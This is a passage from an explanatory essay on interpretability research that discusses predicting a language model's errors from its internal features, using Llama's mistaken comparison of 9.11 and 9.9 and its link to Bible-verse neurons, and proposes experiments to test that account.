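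Huang and colleagues conclude that the most reliable predictors are features the model uses to produce its answers. They predicted individual answers from one model, whereas Li and colleagues, in the study of parentheses, compared many models to predict which rule each had learned. This difference could explain why their conclusions seem to conflict. Predicting which decimals Llama will get wrong is more like predicting individual answers, so it makes sense to start with the neurons that affect its answers.

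However, the method can't simply be applied to decimals. Huang and colleagues used prompts on which the model did fairly well, and they needed at least a partial account of how it reached the right answer. Llama got only 55% of Transluce's questions right, and it is still unclear how it compares decimals. On a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where the researchers knew little about how the model reached its answers, their method did little or no better than the model's confidence.

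Predictions about harder mathematics are still poor. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still succeed after changes to the problem, such as different numbers. In first trials, meant only as baselines for competitors to beat, a probe on the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both scores vary by several points between test runs, so the probe was barely better than chance.

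### Tests that would give the diagnosis predictive force

The simplest test would be to record how active the Bible-verse neurons are on each of Transluce's 1,280 existing queries before the model answers, then check whether the queries with the most activity are the ones it gets wrong. Researchers should also compare these predictions with ones based only on the prompt template and the whole number. If neuron activity doesn't improve on those, it may still help to explain the errors.

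A second test is to change what comes before the question. A passage from Matthew with verse references should make the Bible-verse neurons more active, and a price list should make a decimal reading more natural. Two accounts would then predict different results:

| Added before the question | Llama believes the numbers are verses | The neurons favour 9.11 whatever Llama believes |
|---|---|---|
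| Bible passage | more errors | more errors |
| Bible passage, then a statement that both numbers are decimals | no extra errors | more errors |
| Price list | fewer errors | fewer errors only if the neurons become less active |

The most useful case is the Bible passage followed by a statement that the numbers are decimals. A person who had just read both would have no reason to mistake the decimals for verse numbers, so extra errors would be hard to explain by beliefs. The test would need a control passage of the same length on another subject, since any long passage might affect the answers. In the currency experiment, changing only the symbol made the model less accurate, which gives some reason to expect an effect.

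Researchers could also train two small models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without scripture or references to it. They would replace the removed text with other material to keep the amount equal. If verses are an important cause of the error, the model without scripture should make fewer mistakes on pairs like 9.9 and 9.11. The training-data approach predicts a smaller improvement if versions, dates and section numbers can cause the same error without verses.

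In this experiment, a model that had never seen a Bible verse would have no neurons described as responding to Bible verses, but it might have neurons that have the same effect and are most active on legal clauses or software manuals. If switching those off also reduced its errors, Bible verses would be just one example of the kind of text that teaches a model to put 9.11 after 9.9.
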